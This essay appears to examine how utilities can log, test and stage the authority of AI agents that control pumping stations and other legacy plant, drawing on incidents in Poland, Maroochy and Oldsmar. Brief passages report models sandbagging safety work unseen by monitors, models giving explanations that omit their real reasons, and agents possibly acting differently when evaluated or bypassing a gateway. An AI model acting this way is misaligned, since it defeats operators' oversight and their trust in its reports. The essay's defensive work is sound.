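Losing only the agent is a smaller problem than losing the whole control system, because operators can still send commands from their screens. If both fail, running the pumping stations by hand would be very hard. Suppose customers draw an average of 50 cubic metres an hour and technicians keep each tank between 1.0 and 4.5 metres. Filling takes 2 hours 20 minutes and emptying takes 7 hours, so someone has to visit about five times a day to switch the pump on or off. That is manageable for one station, but 300 stations need about 1,500 visits a day, or nearly 200 eight-hour shifts at an hour a visit. A utility of this size needs a simple automatic fallback at each station, such as a float switch that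 starts and stops the pump without the control centre, and should keep its technicians for the stations where the fallback fails.

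## Keeping records that allow an event to be reconstructed

After operators have stopped an agent and got the plant running again, somebody has to work out what happened. An old controller keeps little evidence, and repairing it can destroy that evidence. In each of the three cases below, people either began with the wrong explanation or never agreed on one. None of the cases involved an AI agent, which would have added another possible cause.

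### Poland, 29 December 2025

Just before New Year's Eve, an intruder disabled equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national cyber security response team, explains that each farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. A remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation sends data to the company that runs the local grid and carries out the company's commands. When the RTUs failed, the grid companies could no longer see or control the farms, which kept generating. The national grid stayed stable, and analyses suggest it would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

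The intruder also reset the farms' firewalls, so investigators could not recover a complete log from any of them. Mikronika, which made some of the RTUs, recovered part of their logs. The recovered entries included login attempts on 25 December at every site with its RTUs, but not the exact command that later disabled them.

The same day, the intruder attacked a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the damage. Windows computers at that plant had kept detailed logs, and investigators traced suspicious activity back to March, but they could not fully confirm that the same intruder was behind the activity in both the spring and late 2025.

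A smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had much less evidence. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated the stoppage as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks that day, and without that knowledge the contractors might well have continued to be blamed.

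Staff found the PLCs stopped and locked with a password. At about 7:30 they began resetting the PLCs to factory settings and reloading the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the reset erased the PLCs' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attack was still going on when the repairs began, and the intruder remained in the network until about 10:10.

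The staff understandably put the heating first, since it was December in Poland. The password may also have kept them from copying the logs. Photographing each PLC's front panel before a reset is an easy precaution, and CERT Polska's report includes one such photograph, taken shortly after the attack.

The investigators had to work backwards from the damage. They first guessed that someone had left a controller exposed to the internet, but ruled that out. They then found that the intruder had come from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that the wind farm and the damaged site both used to communicate with the grid company. The analysis took more than three months.

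| Record | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Logs in the plant's PLCs | Staff erased them during the repair |
| Logs in the controller through which the intruder entered | The intruder damaged the controller, and a laboratory recovered nothing useful |
| Logs in the wind farm's firewall | The intruder erased them with a reset |
| Event database in the wind farm's mobile router | Survived a reset |
| Traffic logs from the plant's network | Survived |
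| The mobile network operator's logs | Survived |

Investigators could reconstruct most of the event from the last two by matching their times. The router's database was available by luck, because the router ran an older version of its software, which kept the database through a factory reset for diagnostic purposes.

The traffic logs showed that the intruder had connected to three PLCs on 25 December and, on the day of the attack, to two of the drives that set motor speed. Investigators could not establish why the intruder had contacted the PLCs, or whether anything on the drives had changed.

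The intervals between requests to ten other devices were more informative. They led CERT Polska to conclude with high confidence that a program had sent the requests, not a person typing. Such timing evidence could help distinguish an agent's commands from an operator's, but not from another program's.

### Sewage faults that looked like bad installation

In 2000, a control centre in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, commanded 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. Starting in February, pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. The engineer in charge recalled that it was easier at first to blame installation errors, according to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Even after staff reinstalled all the software, the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system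 could not have produced by itself.

An investigator named Yager, from the contractor that had installed the system, began recording every message on the radio network. The false messages seemed to come from station 14. Yager visited the station, found it in working order and changed its number to 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to be false. The new number let Yager distinguish the real station from the impostor, which the controllers could not do, at least until the intruder switched to another number.

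On 23 April police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for the same contractor until the previous December. The start-up and shut-down times of a laptop in the car matched the attacks in Yager's log, and the faults stopped when Boden was arrested. By then 800,000 litres of raw sewage had spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

At the trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or a mistake by council employees could have produced the logged messages in the charges. He pointed to identical messages sent on one day from three different addresses. Two engineers testified that the messages from two of the addresses came from staff trying to repair the damage. The addresses alone could not show this, so the court needed testimony from people who knew what the staff had been doing. The log of an agent's mistake would also mix harmful commands with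 corrections, because operators start sending corrections as soon as they notice a fault. The harmful commands and the corrections look alike if the log records everyone's commands under one address.

The court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. In May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions but left the sentence unchanged, according to the court record at Queensland Judgments. Abrams and Weiss write instead that his appeal failed.

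### An intruder or a typing error at Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed the cursor move at about 8 a.m. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the operator was not alarmed, because supervisors often watched the system remotely. At 1:30 p.m. the cursor moved again and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls the water's acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately restored the original setting. Officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water.

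The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called the event an unlawful intrusion in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). Six days after the event, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) stated as fact that unidentified actors had gained access to the control system. At the end of 2022, Idaho National Laboratory, working from public accounts, still treated the event as an attack.

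The dispute began the following spring. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported that the FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called it a "non-event" and said that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The FBI's statement is weaker, because failing to confirm an intrusion does not rule one out. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open.

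WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, had suggested early on that an authorized user might have entered 11,100 by mistake. The user might have meant to enter 111 but left the last two zeros of the old value in place.

Good records would probably have quickly settled what happened at Oldsmar. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the plant's staff shared usernames and passwords, so a login could not identify a person. A reliable list of remote sessions would have shown whether anyone was connected at 1:30 p.m., and a log of input devices would have shown whether the number was typed on the plant's own keyboard. An AI agent that clicks buttons in an operator's session would leave evidence as ambiguous as Oldsmar's, and would also get staff used to seeing the cursor move by itself.

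### The record of one command

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set up logging so that they can trace an AI system's decisions afterwards, and to give the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from any user's or machine's. Their example of an audit trail, for a system that only reads data and recommends maintenance, includes times, inputs and outputs. If an agent sends commands, the record also has to cover each command's path to the motor.

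Suppose the agent asks one night to run pump 2 for 30 minutes, while customers are drawing 20 cubic metres an hour. The station has the motor-current sensor described earlier but no separate breaker. An operator stopped the pump by hand earlier that night, so the gateway holds the request for a person to approve.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's own account, which nobody else uses |
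| Version | Model release 7; written instructions, version 14 |
| Inputs | Level 2.1 m at 02:00:00; motor current zero at 02:10:54; demand forecast; electricity price |
| Request, 02:11:00 | Run pump 2 for 30 minutes |
| Stated purpose | Refill the tank before the morning peak, while electricity is cheap |
| Gateway decision, 02:11:01 | Passed all checks in rule set 9; held because an operator stopped this pump at 00:50 |
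| Human approval, 02:12:30 | Named operator, who saw the level, its age and the motor current |
| Message sent, 02:12:31 | 00 2A 00 00 00 06 07 06 00 0B 00 01 |
| Readback, 02:12:32 | Register 12 holds 1 |
| Independent measurement | Motor current normal at 02:12:44; level 2.13 m at 02:15 and 2.58 m at 02:30 |
| End of run, 02:42:31 | PLC's time limit expires; register 12 holds 0 |
| Independent measurement | Motor current still normal at 02:42:34, 02:42:44 and 02:42:54; alarm |

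This record shows that the agent requested something its rules allowed, a person approved it, and the PLC's program ended the run on time. The current readings show that the motor kept running anyway. The fault therefore lies somewhere after the program, probably in the relay or the contactor, so the technician knows where to look first. Without the current readings, the record would look like a normal half-hour of pumping.

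The agent should supply only its request and stated purpose to the record. The gateway can log its own decision and the inputs it passed to the agent, a network tap can copy the message, and the sensor can report over its own link. If the agent compiled the whole record, any misunderstanding it had would appear in every row.

The raw message is worth keeping even though few people can read it. To set a speed of 45 hertz, the agent must write 450 to the speed register. If it writes 45, the message contains 00 2D instead of 01 C2. A log that translated the message back into "45" would hide the mistake. However, the message row shows only what passed the tap.

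The version row matters because suppliers replace models and utilities edit the agent's instructions. An investigator who questions today's agent about a command from last March may be questioning different software. The record also has to contain what the agent read and wrote at the time, because even the same model may answer differently when run again.

The records should also include requests that the gateway refused. If an agent tries to write 510, then 505, then 500 to a speed register with a limit of 500, it has broken no rule, but an engineer would want to know about the sequence.

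A log of the agent's commands can't by itself show that the agent didn't cause an event. If pump 2 starts at 4 a.m. and the agent's log is empty, the command may have come from another sender, or from the agent by a route that bypasses the gateway. Abrams and Weiss report the Maroochy engineer's advice that a SCADA system must record every access to a device and every command, especially from remote sites.

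### Clocks and storage

Records can be matched by time only if the clocks agree. Suppose an operator sends a pump a stop command at 02:19:40, and the agent overrules it with a start command at 02:20:00. The gateway logs the agent's command at the correct time, but the SCADA server's clock is 30 seconds fast, so it logs the operator's command at 02:20:10. In the combined records, the operator appears to have corrected the agent. A clock that gains one second a day is 30 seconds fast after a month.

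The usual way to keep clocks in agreement is to set every device from one source. Some old controllers can't do this, so their clocks need to be checked against the correct time every day and the difference logged. Recording all times in universal time also helps, because local time repeats an hour when the clocks go back in autumn.

The Polish cases are a strong reason to keep the record off the PLC. It should also be off the agent's server, somewhere the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. If the plant already sends its readings out through a one-way link, the record can use that link too. CERT Polska recommends central logging, where supported, for the devices that connect a plant to a private mobile network.

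The records need little storage space. If each of 300 stations starts and stops its pump four times a day, the agent sends 2,400 commands a day. At a generous 50 kilobytes per command, including everything the agent read, the records take up 120 megabytes a day. That is about 44 gigabytes a year, so an ordinary laptop could store several years of them.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the records, because the cause of an event may be much older than the event. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder's activity began 11 days before the turbine stopped. At some of the wind farms it began three weeks before the damage, and at the large plant about nine months before. A log overwritten every week would have lost the start of the activity in all three cases.

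### What a stated purpose proves

The purpose stated in the tank's record proves that the agent wrote those words before the pump started, but not that cheap electricity was the reason. Research in 2025 and 2026 has found that language models' explanations can leave out what shaped their answers. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without saying so.

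A stated purpose is much better at exposing mistakes, and checking it requires no insight into the model. If the Oldsmar software had required a reason and somebody had entered "raise slightly, to 111", nobody would have spent two years wondering whether 11,100 was a mistake. A purpose can also contradict the recorded inputs, for instance if the agent cites cheap electricity when the recorded price is the highest of the day.

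The agent's reason for a command needs to be on record before the command goes out. If someone asks the agent afterwards why it started a pump, its inputs may already include the outcome, and it can produce a reason that fits that outcome.

What an AI agent does is better evidence of its motives than what it says, as it is with people. Boden told the police that he used the laptop for study, letters and the family business. The evidence against him included the laptop's start-up times and a program on it whose only practical use was to reach the council's sewage system.

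Once a utility has a few hundred records, it can test an agent's stated reasons. If the agent pumps at night because electricity is cheap, it should pump less on nights when electricity is expensive. Engineers can also run a copy of the agent on the recorded inputs, changing only the price and repeating the test many times at each price because the answers vary. If the copy asks to start the pump in 18 of 20 trials at the low price and 17 of 20 at the high one, the price probably had little effect on the decision. This second test requires the exact inputs and the same model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

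That still wouldn't reveal what the agent was after, only that the stated reason was not the main one.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their life. The supplier and the organisation using the system will each have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short at the large Polish plant, where the earliest traces were about nine months old when the damage occurred.

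The Act also requires oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to disregard the system's output and to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. An organisation that has reason to think the system it uses is dangerous must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

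Many industrial agents may fall outside the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, says that a system has to meet several conditions together, the first being that its intended use is as a "safety component". European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
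|---|---|---|
| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages |

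The two sides of the electricity row are hard to tell apart, and none of the examples is an agent that runs pumps. An agent that only picks the cheapest hour to pump resembles demand forecasting, which the Commission leaves out. An agent that could run a town's tank dry seems closer to a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, which the Commission includes because such a system directly affects road safety.

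A supplier can also argue that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed category. It then has to document that assessment before the system goes on sale or into service, and the European Union's amending regulation says national authorities should be able to request it. A utility considering buying an agent could ask for the same document.

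## Testing an agent and widening its authority by stages

A utility with good sensors, fixed limits, trained staff and complete records still has to decide what the agent may do. The main official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to start with little access and autonomy, and to increase both gradually. If the agent fails, the organisation should reduce the agent's autonomy.

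The guidance mostly concerns office IT, and for industrial plant it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance. It recommends sorting an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, but doesn't specify whether starting a pump is low-risk. Dosing chlorine would not count as low-risk, but starting pump 2 might at a station with a separate breaker, because a bad start there normally wastes only some electricity.

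### Four stages

For the pumping station, widening the agent's authority gradually could mean four stages.

| Stage | Tests before entry | Evidence to collect | Grounds for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Commands from its account fail by every route | Its predictions of the next tank level, beside the readings | It tries to send a command, or treats an old reading as current |
| Advises | Its predictions are as good as a water balance; it notices faults replayed from old records | Each recommendation, what the operator did, what happened next | It recommends something the limits forbid, or misses a fault that operators caught |
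| Writes with approval | Correct commands on a spare PLC; a working current sensor; a practised way to stop the agent | Each command's effect, from a measurement independent of the PLC | Nobody can confirm an effect, or approvers pass wrong requests in drills |
| Writes alone within limits | A long enough clean trial; a calculated worst case; a fallback program that works | The same, plus random checks by an engineer | A failed sensor, a new model version, or conditions outside the trial |

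In the reading stage, the network has to block the agent's commands, because telling the agent not to send any is not enough. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models moved physical equipment within minutes in a laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen.

In the advising stage, an operator's agreement is weak evidence that the agent's advice was right, because automation bias inclines people to accept it. A better test would be for an engineer to decide from the same readings before seeing the agent's recommendation, perhaps one time in 20. Any disagreement is worth studying, whoever was right.

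The utility can widen authority one command and one station at a time. An agent might stop the pump on its own, need approval to start it, and only advise on its speed. The utility can withdraw authority just as selectively. If a current sensor burns out, the agent loses the start command at that station only. If the agent has misunderstood how to read a tank level, it should lose the start command everywhere, because the same agent runs all 300 stations.

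People may be slow to take authority away, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. At the station, the gateway could withdraw the agent's access to the start command as soon as the current sensor stops reporting, and the fallback program would take over the pumping.

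### Simulators, spare controllers and shadow running

In a simulation, the agent's commands go to a computer model of the plant. Engineers can let a simulated tank overflow a thousand times and test how the agent handles faults that would be too rare or too dangerous to wait for in the real plant.

A hardware-in-the-loop test uses a real PLC on a bench, wired to a computer that imitates the sensors and the motor. The agent's command reaches the PLC through the real gateway, as a real message. This can expose a register number that is off by one, a speed of 45 where the PLC expects 450, or a pump that restarts by itself after a power cut. The test needs a spare PLC of the same model running the same program, which may be hard to find for a controller that is 30 years old. The utility also has to be able to do without that spare if the test ruins it. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours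 and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an AI model permanently disabled a PLC in a 2026 test by the security company Forescout.

In shadow running, the agent receives live readings and decides what it would do, but its commands aren't sent to the equipment. This shows how the agent copes with lost polls and hot Sundays, but not what its commands would have done. For example, if the agent would start the pump at 2.4 metres but the existing program waits until 2.0, the levels the agent sees from then on result from the program's choice. Engineers can use a water balance to estimate what would have happened under the agent's commands, but the estimate gets worse with every hour of uncertain demand. Shadow running also doesn't show how the agent would respond if one of its commands failed.

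PLC SCADA Academy (2026), a blog about industrial programming, recommends choosing between simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests according to risk. It also warns against taking a test's expected results from the AI-generated code it checks, because the code and the test can then contain the same misunderstanding.

Simulators have a similar weakness, because their builders usually work from the same drawings, register list and historian that the operators rely on. If the historian holds only the run register and a tank level every 15 minutes, a model fitted to those records will stop the pump whenever register 12 changes to 0, because that is what always happened in the data. The agent could practise for years without encountering a welded relay. A simulator built from Taum Sauk's drawings would have shown the pumps stopping before water reached the top of the wall. One fitted to past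 startups at Texas City would have reproduced a displayed level that fell as the tower heated up, regardless of the actual level.

The survey of what operators can observe already covers what would happen if each reading were false, so engineers can turn each of its rows into a simulated fault, such as a pump that keeps running after register 12 changes to 0. Someone other than the simulator's builder should choose the faults. Engineers can also compare the simulator with a measurement that nobody used to build it. If a new current sensor shows that the real pump runs for 4.6 hours a day and the simulated one runs for 4.0, the simulator is wrong about either the pump or the demand. The simulator will still lack any faults that nobody has thought of.

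The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. An agent could easily recognise a simulator with no missing readings as a test. Shadow running on live data is harder to distinguish from normal operation, though the agent might notice that its commands never have any effect. The agencies also say that many evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording, so each simulated fault is worth running several times with differently worded instructions.

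### Checking each action in a simulator first

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) presents a framework that simulates each action before the plant carries it out. A language model proposes an action, a simulator predicts the result, and a checking step compares it with the plant's limits. If the action fails the check, the framework sends the model a description of the problem and prompts it again. If the model runs out of attempts, a cautious fallback program or a person is supposed to take over.

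One test of an agent's planning used 180 random maps of plant states, some of them faults, with the permitted steps between them. The largest had 25 states and 300 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route from fault to normal operation on every map within five retries, and its first answer was right 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the map. A small open model, Llama 3.2, solved only 30% of the largest maps. Every map was complete and correct, unlike the documents at many old plants.

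The control task was to hold two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller, the standard industrial program that adjusts its output according to the size, duration and trend of the error. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| | PID controller | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated heaters | 0.21 | 0.62 |
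| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |

Both did worse on the real heaters. The language model averaged 34 seconds per decision on them, compared with 12 in the simulation. The simulated heaters paused while the model was deciding, but the real ones kept heating, so the readings no longer matched its predictions and it needed more retries. The pause made the experiment repeatable but removed one of the main difficulties of running a plant with a slow agent.

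The models also got some physics wrong. They sometimes ignored heat losses, and in one comparison they predicted a temperature that was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds. When the retries ran out in the heater test, the framework sent the best action found so far, apparently even if that action had failed the checks. A plant would need to use the fallback instead. Today's models are far better than GPT-3.5 and would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but conditions in a tank will still change while a model works out its answer.

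### Routine commands and exceptions

In a University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) connected agents to a laboratory production line through digital twins, which are software models that stay synchronised with the equipment. Users described 50 tasks in ordinary language, and the agents' plans worked for 44.

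Xia also gave the agents 100 recorded situations and compared the command they chose in each with the correct one. About two thirds of the situations were routine, and the rest were exceptions such as missing parts or failed sensors. GPT-4o chose correctly in every routine situation but in only 41% of the exceptions.

In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The model should have alerted a supervisor, but it ran the conveyor backwards, explaining that this might clear a jam. The explanation scored three out of five for plausibility, so a busy approver might well have accepted it.

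After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o got all 100 right. Training didn't help every model in this way.

| Model | Routine, before and after training | Exceptions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 41% → 100% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 53% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Mistral 7Bx8 | 34% → 61% | 19% → 9% |

The Mistral model's overall score rose from 29% to 45%, but it got worse at exceptions. A utility that looked only at the overall score would have missed that decline. This is a good reason to send an agent back a stage after each model update until it passes the tests again, with exceptions scored separately.

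### Machines that report success and do nothing

An October 2026 experiment by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich came closer to the problem of old controllers. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) simulated a small factory in which a conveyor carries plates between six stations that add wooden blocks, inspect them and send them out.

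They compared three arrangements: a single agent in charge of everything, a coordinating agent that directed an agent at each station, and station agents that messaged each other without a coordinator. All three used the same open model, Google's Gemma 4, and attempted each of nine tasks ten times. They completed every run of the five simplest tasks, but faults that no machine reported were harder. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

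| Hidden fault | Single agent | Coordinator | No coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station has only defective blocks | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| A station reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate but doesn't | 40% | 100% | 50% |

No arrangement was reliable on all three faults. When the blocks were defective, the coordinator mostly kept sending plates between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Its two successful runs took 258 and 292 actions, for a job that needs 18 if the agent already knows about the fault. Retrying does little harm in a simulated factory, but a real pump motor that started that often might burn out. A gateway's limit on starts would have stopped the loop earlier.

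The agents could find these faults because they had evidence that didn't come from the faulty machine. An inspection station checked the finished plates, and the simulator gave the agents the current state of the factory before each decision. When Köhle and colleagues withheld that state information from the single agent, its success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. The agent could no longer tell a broken conveyor from its own mistake about where the plate was. At a pumping station that returns only a readback, an agent would have neither kind of evidence.

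Köhle and colleagues suggest another use for such agents, in which the agent writes a production sequence and tests it in simulation, and an engineer approves it before it runs on real equipment. This suits old plant better than live control because the engineer has time to check the sequence and the agent doesn't have to react to stale readings. *Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) proposes a similar role, in which an agent helps engineers identify what could go wrong before a machine is installed but doesn't approve the machine.

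### Learning controllers on working plants

AI has already controlled some real plants for long periods, using reinforcement learning rather than language models. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions, often in a simulator, and learns which ones score best. These programs adjust particular controls and don't read manuals or write plans.

In March 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that such a program had run a chemical plant for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). According to a later account by Yokogawa, the program controlled a distillation tower for butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been setting two valves by hand because the automatic control couldn't handle changes in the weather and other disturbances. The program had to keep the liquid level steady without wasting steam, which it learned to do on a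 simulator of the plant.

The trial lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI*, the program controlled the tower for almost a year before the owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, agreed to adopt it officially. Yokogawa (2023) announced the adoption in March 2023. The longer run was a much better test than the first 35 days, which were all in winter.

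In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several such programs were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa first trained the programs on a simulator, then evaluated them, and finally connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. These figures are preliminary because a detailed evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa has a commercial interest in them because it sells the system.

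Factories have also given AI some control. OEM Magazine's *Siemens* reports that the consumer goods company P&G has installed hundreds of industrial computers beside its PLCs, and that AI models on these computers correct production in real time.

These plants had far better measurements than the pumping station. Both Yokogawa deployments worked through plant-wide control systems, and P&G's computers exchange data with the PLCs at high speed. These deployments are good evidence that AI can control well-instrumented equipment for months, but little evidence that it can control a station with one level reading every 15 minutes. The laboratory experiments also had frequent readings, and Xia says that the Stuttgart approach is less applicable to tightly coupled legacy systems.

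### What 300 clean commands show

In July 2026, Australia's cyber security agency advised organisations using agents for cyber defence to increase the agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Statistics can quantify that confidence for an agent that sends commands.

Suppose the agent has sent 300 commands with approval, and none has failed. If each command fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

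chance of 300 commands without a failure = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent with a 1% chance of failing on each command would still complete 300 commands without a failure about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%). At the usual 95% confidence, such a trial rules out failure rates above about 1% but not lower ones. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean commands.

Across 300 stations, the agent would send about 2,400 commands a day.

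| Clean commands | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate, all stations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 24 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 4 days |

Fixed limits would make most of these failures harmless, but 24 a day is still a lot for operators to sort out. At eight commands a day, one station takes more than five weeks to send 300 commands and over a year to send 3,000. By the same calculation, the coordinator's ten successes in ten laboratory runs with the broken conveyor are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

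Running the trial at all 300 stations would produce 300 commands in three hours, but they would not be independent, because the stations would share one agent, one demand forecast and the same weather. If the conditions that make the agent fail last a whole day, those 300 commands would count for little more than a single trial. Under the same assumption, 300 commands from one station would amount to only about 38 separate trials, and the limit would rise from 1% to about 8%.

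The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice each failure. If the station's signals reveal only half of them, a clean trial rules out only rates above 2%, and if they reveal one in ten, the limit is 10%. If the only signal is a readback, all 300 commands could look successful even if the pump never turned.

A trial may also contain too few exceptions. Suppose exceptions occur once in 1,000 commands, and the agent handles 41% of them correctly, as GPT-4o did in Stuttgart before its extra training. It would have an 84% chance of getting through 300 commands without a failure, yet it would make one or two mistakes a day across all the stations. Engineers therefore have to create exceptions deliberately, in a simulator or on a spare PLC, and count those results separately.

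The utility should write down what counts as a failure before the trial starts. A command that the gateway refuses should count as a failure, or the trial will measure the gateway instead of the agent. The utility can't restart the count after each failure until it gets 300 clean commands in a row, because an agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually manage that. A new model version does require a new count, since the earlier commands came from a different agent.

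### Whether an agent should act at all

Automation engineers disagree about whether agents should act or only advise. Many plants have not had to decide yet, since most have not formally deployed AI agents in operational technology, according to MBT Magazine.

Automation World's *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (2025) presents the cautious view, in which fixed PLC logic controls the machines, AI helps people interpret the data, and the AI's suggestions take effect only if a person approves them. TechTarget argues that the near-term value of industrial agents is in coordinating work, such as checking whether a spare part is in stock before recommending a repair. It also says companies should settle several questions before an agent acts, including what happens if the agent has stale or incomplete data, as it nearly always would at an old pumping station.

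Where telemetry is poor, there is a strong case for limiting the agent to giving advice. The utility can't count failures that nobody sees, so a trial can't provide the evidence to justify giving the agent more authority. People also know things that never reach the historian, such as that a water main burst this morning. An operator who misreads a level usually does so at one station, while an agent may repeat the mistake at 300. The benefits of letting the agent control equipment may also be small. Xia considers conventional PLC control more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks, and filling a tank is such a task.

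The case for letting agents act starts with the limits of human operators. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that operators often work from memory under stress, have little practice with rare faults, and must handle them during a flood of alarms. At Texas City, people kept filling the tower for about three hours while little or nothing flowed out. Requiring human approval doesn't necessarily help when telemetry is poor, because an approver in the control room often sees the same 11-minute-old level reading as the agent, and so adds delay but no information.

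Fixed limits also make the agent's judgement less important. With a current sensor and a rule that pumping may start only when the tank level is below 2.3 metres, a technician can reach the station before the tank overflows if the relay welds shut, even if the agent's judgement is poor.

Some companies combine the two approaches. In the Siemens design that OEM Magazine describes, only one AI at a time has permission to write to the controls. The software checks each proposal against policies and simulations, then presents the decision to an operator.

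The argument for acting within limits is sound as long as the limits don't depend on the missing telemetry. The 2.3-metre rule depends on a correct level reading, and the technician needs the current sensor's alarm. Without those sensors, the agent can safely do very little alone.

Poor telemetry therefore favours limiting the agent to advice, although not because a human approver would judge better. If nobody can see what a command did, human approval doesn't make it safer, and a person who follows bad advice won't see the result either. Where sensors and a breaker limit the harm, requiring approval for every routine start adds little. The same agent could reasonably run the pump alone at one station and only give advice at the next, where the only evidence is the value in register 12.
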